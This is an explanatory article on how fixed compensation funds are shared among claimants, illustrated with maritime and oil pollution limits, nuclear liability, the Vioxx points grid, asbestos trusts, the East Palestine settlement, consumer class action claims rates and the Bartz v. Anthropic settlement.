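Under the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, a shipowner can limit what it owes to an amount based on the size of the ship, unless the owner caused the loss deliberately or recklessly. The convention sets one amount for deaths and injuries and another for all other claims, and claimants share each amount in proportion to their claims. If the first amount doesn't fully cover the death and injury claims, those claimants share the second amount on equal terms with the other claimants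 for the part still unpaid.

Suppose the clinic's $30,000 claim was for an injured patient and half of the $40,000 was set aside for injuries. The clinic would receive that $20,000 and still be owed $10,000. The other $20,000 would be divided in proportion among the clinic's unpaid $10,000, the freelancer's $10,000 and the retailer's $60,000, which pays 25 cents on the dollar. The clinic would end up with $22,500, the freelancer with $2,500 and the retailer with $15,000. This system reserves part of the fund for injured people but doesn't guarantee that they are paid in full before other claimants receive anything. The court can also set money aside for someone, such as an insurer, who may later have to pay a victim and would then have a right to recover that payment from the fund.

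The international oil pollution funds use the proportional rule, and no type of claim has priority. The tanker's owner pays first, up to a limit, and a fund that oil importers pay into covers losses above that, up to a second limit. The treaty requires every claimant to receive the same percentage of their established claim. Because claims can arrive for years, the fund's governing body sets a cautious percentage at first and raises it when the total becomes clearer. The money it holds back covers late claims, though people must generally bring a claim within three years of the damage and never later than six years after the accident.

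The tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999, and about €185 million was available for the damage. The fund first paid 50% of each established claim in 2000, then raised this to 60% and 80% in 2001 and to 100% in 2003. It could do so partly because the French government and the oil company Total, which had large claims of their own, agreed to wait until everyone else had been paid. Claimants did less well after the *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002. The losses far exceeded the roughly €172 million available, and the fund first paid 15% of each claim, later raised to 30%. Governments have since raised the basic limit by half and created an optional extra fund.

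The same method would work for the three-party example. If the administrator had $40,000 and feared that claims might reach $200,000, it could pay 20% of each claim at once, giving the three parties $2,000, $6,000 and $12,000. If no more claims arrived, it could pay another 20%. Since proportional division gives the same totals in instalments as in a single payment, nobody would lose by being paid early or have to return money. Under constrained equal awards, a late claim could reduce the amounts due to earlier claimants after they had spent the money, unless the administrator had held enough back.

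Late claims are a greater problem after a nuclear accident, because radiation can cause cancer decades later. The 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability gives people up to 30 years to claim for death or injury and 10 years for other damage. If the money is likely to run out, claims for death and injury take priority.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act leaves the priorities to a judge. It provides about $16 billion per accident, mostly from payments that every reactor operator must make after an accident at any reactor. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, payments generally cannot go above 15% of it until the court approves a plan for distributing the money or finds that further payments would not prejudice one. The plan must set aside money for injuries not yet discovered, and it can rank different kinds of claims. Under the 15% rule, only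 $6,000 of a $40,000 fund could be paid at first. That protects people who fall ill later, but it would be far too slow for a freelancer whose lost income is already known. A large reserve makes sense only when there is good reason to expect hidden harm.

### When a fund is really limited

All these rules assume that the fund cannot grow. A company that has caused great harm has a reason to claim that its fund is fixed, and in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999) the United States Supreme Court considered what a company must prove before a court can accept that claim.

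Tens of thousands of people were suing Fibreboard over asbestos products it had made, and the company and its insurers disagreed about whether their old policies covered the claims. The company, the insurers and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers agreed on a settlement of $1.535 billion, nearly all of it from the insurers, and asked the court to approve it as a limited fund class action. Members of most class actions for money can leave the class and sue alone, but members of a limited fund class cannot, because those who left could empty the fund before the others were paid.

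The Supreme Court rejected the settlement by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter's opinion identified three features of the older cases in which courts had treated a fund as limited. The maximum value of the fund had to be less than the maximum total of the claims. The whole fund had to go to the claimants. Everyone with the same kind of claim had to share in it fairly.

Fibreboard's settlement had none of these features. The parties had negotiated the $1.535 billion themselves, and no court had independently determined how much the insurers could pay. Fibreboard was worth about $235 million but was contributing only $500,000 of its own money. The settlement also left out many people with similar claims. Some of the same lawyers had separately settled about 45,000 of those people's cases, which gave the lawyers a conflict of interest. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the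 settlement was realistic, since Fibreboard might have lost its dispute with the insurers, which would have left the victims with much less.

Breyer's objection has some force, because victims may be better off with a certain $1.5 billion than with a chance of more. That justifies offering them the settlement, but it doesn't justify stopping them from refusing it. The majority's test also implies that, before dividing the $40,000 in the three-party example, someone should check whether it is all the money available. If it is only what the operator's insurer agreed to pay, and the operator has another $50,000 in the bank, the real fund is $90,000, and the proportional rule would pay 90 cents on the dollar instead of 40.

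## How do mass tort settlements pay unequal injuries?

Dividing money in proportion to claims requires knowing the size of each claim. The court in *Burchfield v. Bevans* knew the sizes because seven people had already won judgments. In a mass tort, where one product or event injures thousands of people, courts could not try every case within the victims' lifetimes. Instead, lawyers for the two sides usually agree on a formula that estimates each claim from a few facts.

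*Allocation Methodology*, an article by the mediator Cathy Yanni for the dispute resolution firm JAMS, describes the usual steps. The settlement's designers choose the categories of injury and decide what proof of exposure and harm claimants must give. Each claim then gets a starting value from a *settlement grid*, a table that sets an award or a number of points for each type and severity of injury. Deductions for factors such as age, weight and smoking lower that value. A reserve covers people whose losses far exceed what the grid allows for, and claimants who disagree with their award can usually appeal.

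### How Vioxx users earned points

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after its researchers found that the drug doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes (Insurance Journal, 2007). Tens of thousands of people sued, but heart attacks are common, and it is hard to show that a drug caused a particular one. Merck had won 11 of the 16 cases decided by the time it settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx deal may cause pain*.

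In its Vioxx settlement with the plaintiffs' lawyers, Merck (2007) promised $4.85 billion, about $4 billion of it for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes. Claimants needed medical records of the injury and evidence that they had received at least 30 pills within 60 days and had taken the drug within 14 days before the injury. They did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused their injury. This was a large concession, because Merck had long argued that the drug did harm only after 18 months of use.

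A committee with three members from each side reviewed rejected claims and could admit them by majority vote. Merck's three members could also admit a claim by themselves if there was evidence that the person had taken Vioxx and then suffered a covered injury. Merck's total payment was fixed, so admitting another claimant spared it a lawsuit at no extra cost but reduced the other claimants' awards. The agreement therefore let Merck admit only 2,500 more claimants this way once more than 70% of those reviewed had qualified.

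Points for a heart attack depended on age, length of use and which of six injury levels applied. The grid gave 1,000 points to someone in the youngest age group who died, or survived with the worst heart damage, after more than 30 months of use. It gave 39.2 points to someone over 79 with the mildest injury and less than two months of use.

The administrator then adjusted the points for the date of the injury. People injured between March 2000 and April 2002, before Merck strengthened the warning on the label, got 15% more points, while people who started the drug after the change got 15% fewer. Taking Vioxx on most days could add 20% to the points, and taking it on fewer than half of days reduced them by 30%. The administrator also made deductions for other heart risks, such as 30% for smoking, 55% for an earlier heart attack and 95% for using illegal drugs within the previous year. Each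 of these deductions applied to the points that remained after the previous ones.

The agreement works through the case of a 50-year-old with a level 2 injury, the most serious that a living claimant could have:

| Step | Change | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age 50, level 2 injury, 18 to 30 months of use | | 572.92 |
| Date of injury (+15%) and irregular use (−10%) | +5% | 601.57 |
| Obesity | −17.5% | 496.30 |
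| Controlled high cholesterol | −20% | 397.04 |
| Controlled high blood pressure | −20% | 317.63 |
| Unclear family history of heart disease | −15% | 269.98 |

The health deductions removed 55% of this person's points. These deductions were a rough substitute for proof that Vioxx caused the heart attack. A jury that doubts causation has to award full damages or nothing. The points system instead paid everyone who qualified, but paid less to people who were more likely to have had a heart attack anyway.

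### How a point became money

The administrator could not put a price on a point until every claim had its points:

value of a point = (money for heart attacks − fixed and extraordinary payments) / total points

Each heart attack point was ultimately worth $1,865.01, according to the Plaintiffs' Negotiating Committee's *Disbursement Schedule for Final Vioxx Settlement Payment*. The 50-year-old's 269.98 points would have been worth about $503,500 before legal fees, compared with $1.12 million if they had been in good health. The grid determined how many points each claim received, and the proportional rule determined what each point was worth. If the claimants had earned twice as many points in total, each point would have been worth half as much.

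People had to give up their right to sue before they knew this figure. FindLaw estimated at the time that a point could be worth from less than $1,000 to more than $2,500. A nonsmoker in his late fifties with 74 points had to decide whether to accept somewhere between $74,000 and $185,000. At the final value, he would have received about $138,000.

The administrator first paid 40% of each estimated award so that claimants didn't have to wait for the final count. The committee's sample calculation shows a first payment of $76,600 for 100 points, which implies an estimate of about $1,915 a point. That estimate was nearly 3% too high, but nobody had to return money because so much was still in reserve. In the same example, the claimant keeps about $97,000 of a $186,501 award after legal fees, costs and money held back for medical bills.

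Someone with fewer than 10 points for a heart attack could take a flat $5,000 or choose a new review by the *special master*, a person appointed by a court or government to decide or supervise awards. The special master could give between 0 and 5 points but had to average 2.5. At the final point value, 2.5 points were worth about $4,660, so the flat payment was slightly better than the average result of a review. Claimants with more points had 15 days to appeal to the special master, whose decision was final.

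The points did not depend on income or family. Two 50-year-olds with the same medical history scored the same, even if one supported three children and the other lived alone. A reserve of $195 million partly made up for this in the heart attack cases. It paid up to $600,000 per person to people who could document at least $250,000 in unreimbursed medical costs and past lost wages. Future earnings did not count, although they are usually the largest financial loss when a working parent dies.

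### The case for averaging, and against it

*Damage averaging* occurs when a settlement formula ignores some differences between claims and so pays claims of different worth alike. *Damage Averaging* (2017), an article in the Texas Law Review, gives the example of a drug that slightly damages one person's liver and leaves another paralyzed. At trial they would win $50,000 and $1 million. A settlement grid might pay them $75,000 and $750,000, which reduces the paralyzed person's award from 20 times the other's to 10 times.

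The article nevertheless defends the practice, mainly because examining every detail of thousands of claims would be slow and expensive. Suppose that in the three-party example it cost $5,000 to measure each loss precisely, and the money came out of the fund. Measuring all three losses would cost $15,000 and leave $25,000, of which the retailer's proportional share would be $15,000. An equal split of the full $40,000 would need no measurement and would give the retailer $13,333, only $1,667 less.

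Grids are also more consistent than juries. The first Vioxx jury awarded $253 million, and most plaintiffs in later trials got nothing. Many people with strong claims would sensibly accept less than they would win on average at trial to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

The objection is that averaging underpays the people with the worst injuries. Merck could cancel the Vioxx settlement if fewer than 85% of eligible claimants joined, and a settlement with workers who became ill after the World Trade Center attack required 95%. People with small claims usually outnumber people with large ones, so lawyers trying to reach such a threshold have a reason to make small awards generous. The article acknowledges that the causes of this underpayment still need empirical study. Grids also differ widely in how much they average. In the Vioxx heart attack grid, the highest starting score was more than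 25 times the lowest.

### When strong claims leave

If people can refuse a settlement and sue alone, those with the strongest claims may leave if it underpays them. Suppose the $40,000 is an offer to settle with all three parties, and the operator could afford to pay any judgment. Each party could instead sue alone, with a 50% chance of winning and legal costs of $4,000. The retailer could expect $26,000 on average from suing, which is $30,000 (half of $60,000) minus the $4,000 in costs.

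| | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result of suing alone | $1,000 | $11,000 | $26,000 |
| Settlement shared equally | $13,333 | $13,333 | $13,333 |
| Shared in proportion to losses | $4,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Shared in proportion to the expected result of suing | $1,053 | $11,579 | $27,368 |

The retailer does better by leaving under equal shares. It also does better by leaving under the proportional rule, because legal costs use up a smaller share of a large claim. With the retailer gone, the operator would offer less. If it offered the other two $14,000 and they shared it in proportion to their losses, the clinic would get $10,500 and would also do better alone.

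Teitelbaum (2012), in *Allocation Rules and the Stability of Mass Tort Class Actions*, modeled how plaintiffs choose whether to stay in a class action or leave. The class is stable if nobody gains by leaving while everyone else stays. Teitelbaum proved that a very large class is stable if it divides the money in proportion to what each member could expect from suing alone. In simulations, dividing it in proportion to losses produced a stable class about two-thirds as often as this rule did, and equal shares did so about a quarter as often. Equal shares are more likely to keep a class stable when the claims are of similar size.

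However, the most stable division is hard to defend as fair. In the example, it pays the freelancer about 11 cents on the dollar and the retailer 46 cents, because small claims are barely worth taking to court. It is also the most expensive to calculate, since someone has to estimate how each case would turn out.

In practice, settlements rarely collapse because claimants refuse them. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found in 2004 that fewer than 1% of class members opt out on average, although the rate was highest in mass torts. More than 99% of eligible claimants joined the Vioxx settlement, which was not a class action and required each person to enroll. But refusing was difficult, because any lawyer who enrolled a client had to recommend the settlement to all eligible clients and, as far as ethics rules allowed, stop representing those who declined. High participation is therefore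 weak evidence that people with strong claims thought the awards were fair. Opt-out rates also don't reflect the size of claims, so if one claimant in a hundred leaves, that person could have a large part of the total loss.

### Lost income or equal payments

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the 2001 attacks, partly to protect the airlines from ruinous lawsuits. Families who accepted an award gave up their right to sue the airlines. The law required the special master, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, to consider each victim's lost income, a factor left out of the later Vioxx points. For a death, Feinberg estimated the earnings the victim would have had, added $250,000 for suffering and $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependents, and subtracted life insurance and similar benefits.

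Awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2 million. Awards for injuries ranged from $500 to $8.6 million. About 97% of the families of people who died took part.

In *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), Feinberg argued that Congress should have paid the same amount for every death. Families often took an award as a judgment on the person they had lost, and they could not see why a banker's life was worth millions more than a firefighter's. Equal payments would also have been faster and caused less resentment. When Feinberg distributed donations for victims of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, he paid the family of each person killed the same amount, about $2.2 million.

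The argument for unequal payments is that the families had suffered different financial losses and were giving up lawsuits of different value. A flat payment per death gives a widow with four children the same amount as parents who never depended on the victim's income. A family that could expect $5 million in court would also have had good reason to refuse a flat $2 million and sue. The Boston families gave up no legal rights in exchange for the donations, so equal payments were easier to justify there.

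Both arguments depend on where the money comes from. Congress put no limit on the September 11th fund, so paying a banker's family less would not have given a firefighter's family more. In a fixed fund, paying one family less does leave more for others, which strengthens the case for at least limiting how much high incomes count. Feinberg partly did this by usually disregarding income above the 98th percentile.

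*Assessing Claims Resolution Facilities* (Hensler, 1990) compares two settlements over the pesticide DDT. The first divided the money equally among class members, and the second used a schedule based on what the claims would have been worth in court. The program for veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange used a schedule based on need.

### Keeping money for people who are not yet ill

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so companies that went bankrupt over asbestos left debts to people who did not yet know they were owed anything. The trust for victims of Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, opened in 1988 and at first processed claims in the order people had filed them. As Hensler describes, a judge soon found that the trust could not keep up with the claims and reopened the plan.

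Asbestos trusts now set a value for each disease and pay everyone a percentage of it:

payment percentage = money available / value of all present and expected future claims

Suppose a trust has $40 million, faces $100 million in present claims and expects another $300 million. Ignoring investment income, it can pay 10% of each claim. If it pays present claimants at that rate and future claims turn out to total $400 million, the remaining $30 million will cover only 7.5% of them. Patients who fall ill later therefore receive less when the estimate is too low, and when it is too high, people who are already sick receive less than the trust could have paid them when they needed the money.

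The trust for Celotex, a building materials company that filed for bankruptcy in 1990, had to make such a cut. The Celotex Asbestos Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) announced a drop from 8% to 7% in June 2023, and the trust's website still listed 7% in August 2026. For a disease with a set value of $100,000, the cut reduced the payment from $8,000 to $7,000.

Nemeroff Law's *Asbestos Trust Funds & Mesothelioma Payouts*, a page from a firm that represents victims, lists current payment rates of 5.1% for the Johns-Manville trust and 100% for the trust of NARCO, a maker of heat-resistant bricks. These percentages don't show how much of a patient's loss the trusts cover, because each trust sets its own claim values and someone exposed to several companies' products can claim from several trusts.

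### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, crews burned the contents of five tank cars. The railroad agreed in 2024 to pay $600 million to people and businesses within 20 miles, and payments were still going out in 2026.

Payments for property depended mainly on distance. Morning Journal's *Settlement will release long list of parties* (2024) lists expected averages of $70,000 within two miles, $15,000 at seven to ten miles and $250 at the outer edge. Businesses could claim their losses separately. According to Fortune (2024), residents within ten miles could also take a payment for injury, but only if they gave up the right to sue over later illnesses, including cancer. Lawyers' fees took up to $180 million. Another $120 million was for injuries, leaving roughly $300 million for property,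 businesses and administration.

The injury formula started everyone at 100 points, worth $25,000, and multiplied this by factors for location, time spent in the area, age, symptoms, treatment and diagnosis. Morning Journal's *Derailment settlement payments to be based on calculated formula* (2024) gives several examples from the plan:

| Resident | Points | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Age 67, in East Palestine, hospitalized with serious lung disease | 141.75 | $35,437 |
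| Age 35, 1.5 miles away, headaches and sore throat, no treatment | 90 | $22,500 |
| Age 10, 3.4 miles away, no symptoms | 41.25 | $10,312 |
| Age 55, 3.6 miles away, runny nose, no treatment | 22.5 | $5,625 |
| Age 48, 7.3 miles away, no symptoms | 6 | $1,500 |

This averages damages much more than the Vioxx grid does. The person hospitalized with lung disease gets less than 1.6 times as much as the person with a sore throat, and a healthy child gets more than an adult with symptoms who lived slightly farther away.

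The plan also set the size of the injury fund and the value of a point, but the fund was too small to pay the claims at that value. At $250 a point, $120 million pays for 480,000 points. The settlement drew more than 30,000 injury claims, so the money would have run out if they had averaged more than 16 points each, fewer than the plan gave for a runny nose 3.6 miles away. The Vioxx settlement avoided this problem by setting the value of a point last. If the East Palestine claims had averaged 40 points, the same method would have made a point worth $100 and the base award $10,000.

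Kroll, the settlement's administrator, instead paid injury claims from a starting amount of $25,000. *Ex-Admin Of Norfolk Southern Deal Denies Disobeying Court* (Santoni, 2025) reports that Kroll said this followed the court's plan. The residents' lawyers argued that Kroll should have divided the money proportionally. The Marietta Times (2025) reports that the judge removed Kroll in June 2025, finding reason to believe that it had overpaid some people, partly by confusing the village of East Palestine with the larger area that shares its zip code.

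The Review's *Kroll settles payment dispute in settlement case* (2025) reports that Kroll acknowledged about $4.8 million in overpayments but said it had repeatedly warned the lawyers that the injury fund, which it put at $129 million, was too small. That December it agreed to pay $17.25 million into the fund. Residents still unpaid for their injuries were due partial payments at the end of the month, a year later than promised, according to The Vindicator's *Payments start in East Palestine settlement* (2026). Appeals had also delayed the property payments. The new administrator expected to make those by the end of June 2026 and to pay business losses later that year, according to Morning Journal's *East Palestine settlement payments to be sent out* (2026).

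Residents had to choose the injury payment by August 22, 2024, before the formula became public. Many expected close to $25,000. One resident, Tamara Lynn Freeze, had already told the judge that it was unfair to make her accept or refuse the settlement without knowing what she would get, according to ABC News' *Few residents opt out of $600 million class action settlement*. The asbestos trusts keep money for people who fall ill later, but these residents had to decide in advance how much to accept for a cancer they might never get. Nearly 200 of them later asked to undo the releases they had signed, and the judge refused because they had made a deliberate choice, according to Courthouse News' *Judge rejects bid to reopen $600M East Palestine derailment settlement*. In September 2026, residents sued their settlement lawyers and a doctor who had told them to expect no long-term health effects,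 according to Morning Journal's *East Palestine suit targets settlement attorneys, doctor* (2026).

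## How much of a settlement reaches the people harmed?

The people who shared the Vioxx money had lawyers who could tell them about the settlement and enroll them. In a consumer class action, a few customers sue on behalf of everyone the company treated the same way, and most of the others first hear about the case when it settles. Those who do nothing lose the right to sue, and in many settlements they also get no money, even if the formula for dividing it is fair.

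The *claims rate* is the share of people entitled to money from a settlement who file a claim. The best evidence on it comes from *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency. The FTC ordered seven large settlement administrators, the firms that send notices and pay claims, to supply data on their biggest consumer settlements from 2013 to 2015, and the final sample had 149 settlements. The law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who has also studied claims rates, called it the best study of them by far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Class Settlement Portal, Other Innovations Could Improve Payouts* (2019).

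### From the notice to the check

People can miss out on compensation because they never see the notice about the settlement. Administrators in the FTC's sample sent about 105 million notices by mail and email, and 13% were undeliverable. In the ten settlements with data on email, people opened 14% of the emailed notices.

Many people who open a notice don't understand it. The FTC also showed sample emails to an online panel. About half of the people who read one understood that it concerned a settlement or refund, and 41% understood what they had to do to get the money. Mentioning the class action in the subject line made the purpose clearer, but fewer people said they would open the email.

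Next, people have to file a claim. The median claims rate was 9%. The weighted mean, which weights each settlement by the number of people notified, was 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have lower rates. At most 2% of people claimed in the bottom tenth of settlements, and at least 34% did in the top tenth.

| Main type of notice | Settlements | Median claims rate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
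| Mailed packet | 55 | 16% | 10% |
| Postcard | 22 | 7% | 6% |
| Email | 26 | 2% | 3% |
| All settlements with a claims process | 116 | 9% | 4% |

Other accounts of these results disagree, partly because some use medians and others use means. Carlton Fields, a law firm, gives 10% for packets, which is the weighted mean. LexBlog gives both the median and the mean for packets but swaps them for email, an error that also appears in one passage of the FTC's report. The FTC's chart and summary support the figures in the table.

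The table isn't proof that packets work better than email, because a company that can mail packets may have better records or closer relationships with its customers. The same caution applies to two other patterns. Postcards with a detachable claim form had a weighted mean of 10%, compared with 5% for postcards without one, and settlements that contacted people more than once had 9%, compared with 4% for those that didn't. Still, a form and a reminder cost little, and there is no sign that either discourages claims.

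Administrators approved 86% of the claims they received, and people cashed 77% of the checks that followed. Multiplying the median claims rate by the share of checks cashed gives a rough figure for a typical settlement:

9% × 77% ≈ 7% of the people notified

Allowing for rejected claims lowers this to about 6%. The calculation mixes a median with a weighted mean, however. Using weighted means throughout gives a better estimate for everyone in the sample taken together:

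4% × 86% × 77% ≈ 2.6%

Out of 10,000 people notified, about 400 filed a claim, 344 had it approved and 265 cashed a check. Nearly all the people who received no money had never filed a claim.

### Paying people who never asked

A company that knows whom it owes, and how much, can send the money without requiring a claim form. The FTC's sample includes 21 settlements that paid this way, and people cashed 55% of the checks. By that measure, a typical settlement that requires claims reaches about 7% of the people it covers.

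People ignore many of these checks because the amounts are small. They cashed 39% of automatically sent checks when the typical payment was under $10, but around 80% when it was $50 or more. Some may also have distrusted a check they did not expect.

Settlements that pay people automatically may not be comparable to those that require a claim. The FTC had asked administrators for settlements with a claims process, and they added automatic ones mainly when they had too few of those. Companies that pay automatically usually have good customer records, so their customers might have responded well to a claim form too. In the settlements that required a claim, some people who received notices were not owed anything, for instance because their product never broke, which makes the claims rate look too low. But the FTC counted only people who received a direct notice, so the total leaves out customers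 the company could not identify.

The FTC's own refund program has a similar gap. When the agency mails checks to known customers, 67% cash them. When it asks people to apply, 5% to 20% apply, and about 95% of those cash their checks. Because one agency runs both kinds of refund, the comparison avoids some differences between programs, but the cases still differ because the FTC asks for claims mostly when its customer records are poor.

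The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates banks and lenders, found claims rates close to the FTC's. Its *Arbitration Study* (2015) could calculate a rate for 105 settlements approved between 2008 and 2012. The median was 8% and the simple average 21%. The weighted mean was 4%, or 11% without one privacy case that covered 190 million people and sent no individual notices. Many of the court files predated the final count, so the true rates may be higher.

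The CFPB also found that about 24 million people received or were due to receive automatic payments in 137 settlements, while 11 million filed claims in 129 settlements. About 30 settlements are in both groups. Yet only 37% of the settlements that offered class members cash paid any of it automatically.

Also in 2015, Fitzpatrick and Robert Gilbert studied 15 settlements with banks over overdraft fees. The FTC notes that two of these required class members to file claims, and that 1.76% of class members were compensated in one and 7.39% in the other. Fitzpatrick and Gilbert concluded that consumer class actions can compensate people well if they pay automatically, by direct deposit or with a standard-sized check instead of a cheaper postcard-sized one. The 15 cases are easier to compare with each other than the FTC's are, because they involved similar complaints against similar companies,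 but banks are unusually well placed to pay their customers.

Even if automatic payment elsewhere reached only half the FTC's 55%, it would still reach about four times as many people as a typical claims process. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer advocacy group, therefore argued that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible. One objection is that a fixed fund pays each person less when more people are paid. A $1 million fund pays 100,000 people $10 each, or 7,000 people about $143 each. But the 93,000 people who would get nothing under a claims process have the same right to the money, and filling in a form doesn't show that someone lost more.

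Claim forms are necessary when nobody knows who was harmed, as with people who bought a grocery item for cash. An operator can often credit its own users' accounts, but it may have no way to identify other injured parties, such as the renters in the PocketOS case. Settlement administrators told the CFPB that parties sometimes use claim forms even when the company's records would be enough to identify the people harmed, because fewer claims can mean a smaller bill.

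When a form is unavoidable, its design can affect how many people file claims. In a settlement over foreign currency fees, simpler forms raised the number of claims from 90,000 to more than 10 million. The CFPB gives these totals as 0.45% and 27% of the class, but the percentages imply different class sizes, so the numbers of claims are a better guide. Over 7 million people filled out one of the simpler forms for just $25. Administrators also reported that requiring documents sharply reduces claims.

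### What newer data adds

Claims rates show little sign of having risen since the FTC's study. Class Defense Blog (2024), written by defense lawyers, cites a study of false-advertising settlements from 2019 and 2020 that found a median rate of 3.9%. Rates are higher for investors, at least when measured in dollars. *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*, by Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen, compared approved claims with estimated losses in more than 350 settlements from 2015 to 2024 and found a median of 44%, with no clear trend. Because this figure measures money, a few large funds could account for much of it. It also depends on a model of how much investors lost.

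Payment itself has improved. Digital Disbursements' *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025) reports that 98% of digital payments succeed, and that 94% of people paid in class actions in 2024 chose one. The company sells digital payments and compares its rate with the FTC's older figures for paper checks. People who choose a payment method have already responded to a notice, so the fair comparison is with the 77% of checks that claimants cashed, not the 55% cashed when payment was automatic. Paying 98% of approved claims would have raised the number of people paid in the FTC's sample from 265 to 337 out of 10,000, but would not have helped the 9,600 who never filed.

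A high claims rate is also harder to interpret than it used to be. Lewis (2026) warns in *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* that law firms, online platforms and automated tools now submit claims in large batches, which can distort participation rates. Some of those claims are fraudulent, so more claims don't necessarily mean more injured people are being paid.

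### Nine in ten books

Claims rates can be very high, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. The company itself caused the harm, rather than an AI agent, but the settlement still had to divide a fixed fund among a very large group. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion payment, which Fortune (2026) put at about $3,000 per book.

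Rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the administrator collected contact details from writers' organizations and more than 170 publishers, and its notices reached rights holders for 99.5% of the works. There was a public list of eligible books, the payment was large, and the Guild urged its members to file. Few consumer settlements have any of these advantages. In half of the settlements in the FTC's sample, the typical payment was $69 or less.

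The 91% rate is the share of works claimed, and a work counts as claimed if either its author or its publisher files. *Advisory Proposals* cites a warning from Authors Alliance, which represents authors, that large publishers probably filed for tens of thousands of works, so the share of individual authors who responded is likely lower.

The rate also leaves out ineligible books. To qualify, a work needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. Some authors missed out because their publisher had failed to register the book, though they can still sue. The publisher Macmillan offered to pay its authors what they lost this way, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

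Each title receives the same amount regardless of sales, and that amount falls as more titles are claimed. Eleven days before the deadline, rights holders had claimed about 54% of the works, and the forecast payment was around $4,876 per work, according to the Authors Guild. A late surge of claims brought the payment back toward $3,000. The Guild's campaign for more claims therefore shifted about $1,700 per work from members who had already filed to later claimants with an equal right to the money.

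The first payments, due in the week of November 23, 2026, were $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. That implies a total of around $3,150 per work. Anthropic owed the rest of the money within 30 days of its stock market listing, which had taken place the week before.

For most trade and university press books, the default split is half to the author and half to the publisher, so two co-authors would get about $790 each. An author who holds all the rights gets the full amount. Educational books have no default because their contracts vary too much. Any claimant can ask for a different split based on the contract, and a special master settles disputes the parties cannot resolve.

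Judge William Alsup, who first handled the case, had suspected that the trade groups would agree on a single split regardless of the merits of individual cases, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The final plan partly addresses this by letting contracts override the default split, but an author who doesn't read the contract may accept half when the contract promises more. A default saves the cost of examining hundreds of thousands of contracts, but it favors whichever side would have received less under the contract.

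### Where the rest of the money goes

Lawyers usually take their fees out of the fund. In 251 settlements with payment data, the CFPB found that class members received $1.09 billion and their lawyers $338 million, so the lawyers got 24% of the total. But Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, found that class members receive only 23% of the settlement amount on average when they have to file claims, and that fees, expenses and charities take the rest.

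The two figures measure different things. The CFPB included automatic payments and left out money that nobody claimed. It also added up all the dollars, so the largest settlements dominate its figure, as Johnston and Zywicki pointed out. In the CFPB's data, fees averaged 56% of settlements worth up to $100,000 and 10% of those worth more than $100 million, so people harmed in a small case can expect a smaller share of the fund.

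Judges can limit lawyers' fees. The lawyers in *Bartz* first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, and the court awarded about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The cut from $187.5 million added about $195 per claimed work. The lawyers also agreed to collect their fees only as class members are paid, which gives them a reason to distribute the money.

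The money that nobody claims has to go somewhere, and the choice affects how hard each side tries to find the missing people. Suppose an agent's mistake costs 1,000 individuals $100 each and 100 businesses $1,000 each. Each group has lost $100,000. The fund is $80,000, so the proportional rule pays 40 cents on the dollar, or $40,000 to each group. But only 9% of the individuals file a claim, compared with 90% of the businesses. Ignoring fees, the results are:

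| Use of the unclaimed money | Individuals | Businesses | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment to claimants | $7,273 | $72,727 | $0 |
| Gift to charity | $3,600 | $36,000 | $40,400 (charity) |
| Return to the company | $3,600 | $36,000 | $40,400 (company) |

A second payment keeps all the money among injured parties, and in this example it pays each claimant 81 cents on the dollar. But it mostly benefits the businesses, and it gives everyone who has filed a reason to hope that others won't. *Bartz* works this way. Claimants share the whole fund after costs and are expected to share any money left after the payments. A charity gets only what would cost too much to distribute.

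A gift to charity can help people who never filed, if the charity works on the same problem, but it doesn't repay anyone's loss. It makes the most sense for sums too small to be worth mailing. But in 28 of the CFPB's 410 cash settlements, all the money went to charity or to the people who had brought the case, and other class members got no cash.

Returning unclaimed money to the company that caused the harm rewards it for an obscure notice or a difficult form, since it saves money whenever someone gives up on a claim. The best argument for returning the money is that companies may offer more per person if they don't have to pay for people who never come forward. That is a reasonable bargain when nobody knows how many people were harmed, but a poor one when the company has their names and addresses.

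### When one group claims less than another

The formula in the example treats every dollar of loss alike, but under a second payment the individuals receive 9% of the money even though they suffered half of the losses. Similarly, in the three-party example, a freelancer who never opened the email would lose $4,000 to the clinic and the retailer. An administrator who looked only at claimants would see nothing wrong.

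The evidence on which groups claim least is weaker. The FTC's data covers whole settlements, so it cannot show whether poorer people or those with smaller losses file less often than others in the same case. Across settlements, the FTC found no meaningful link between payment size and the claims rate, but one administrator told the CFPB that 2% to 6% of people claim when the payment is $25 and 8% to 15% when it is $500. The FTC's result may be weaker than it looks, because about a third of the notices it examined gave no amount. Businesses with staff to handle paperwork seem likely to claim more often than individuals, but these studies did not test that.

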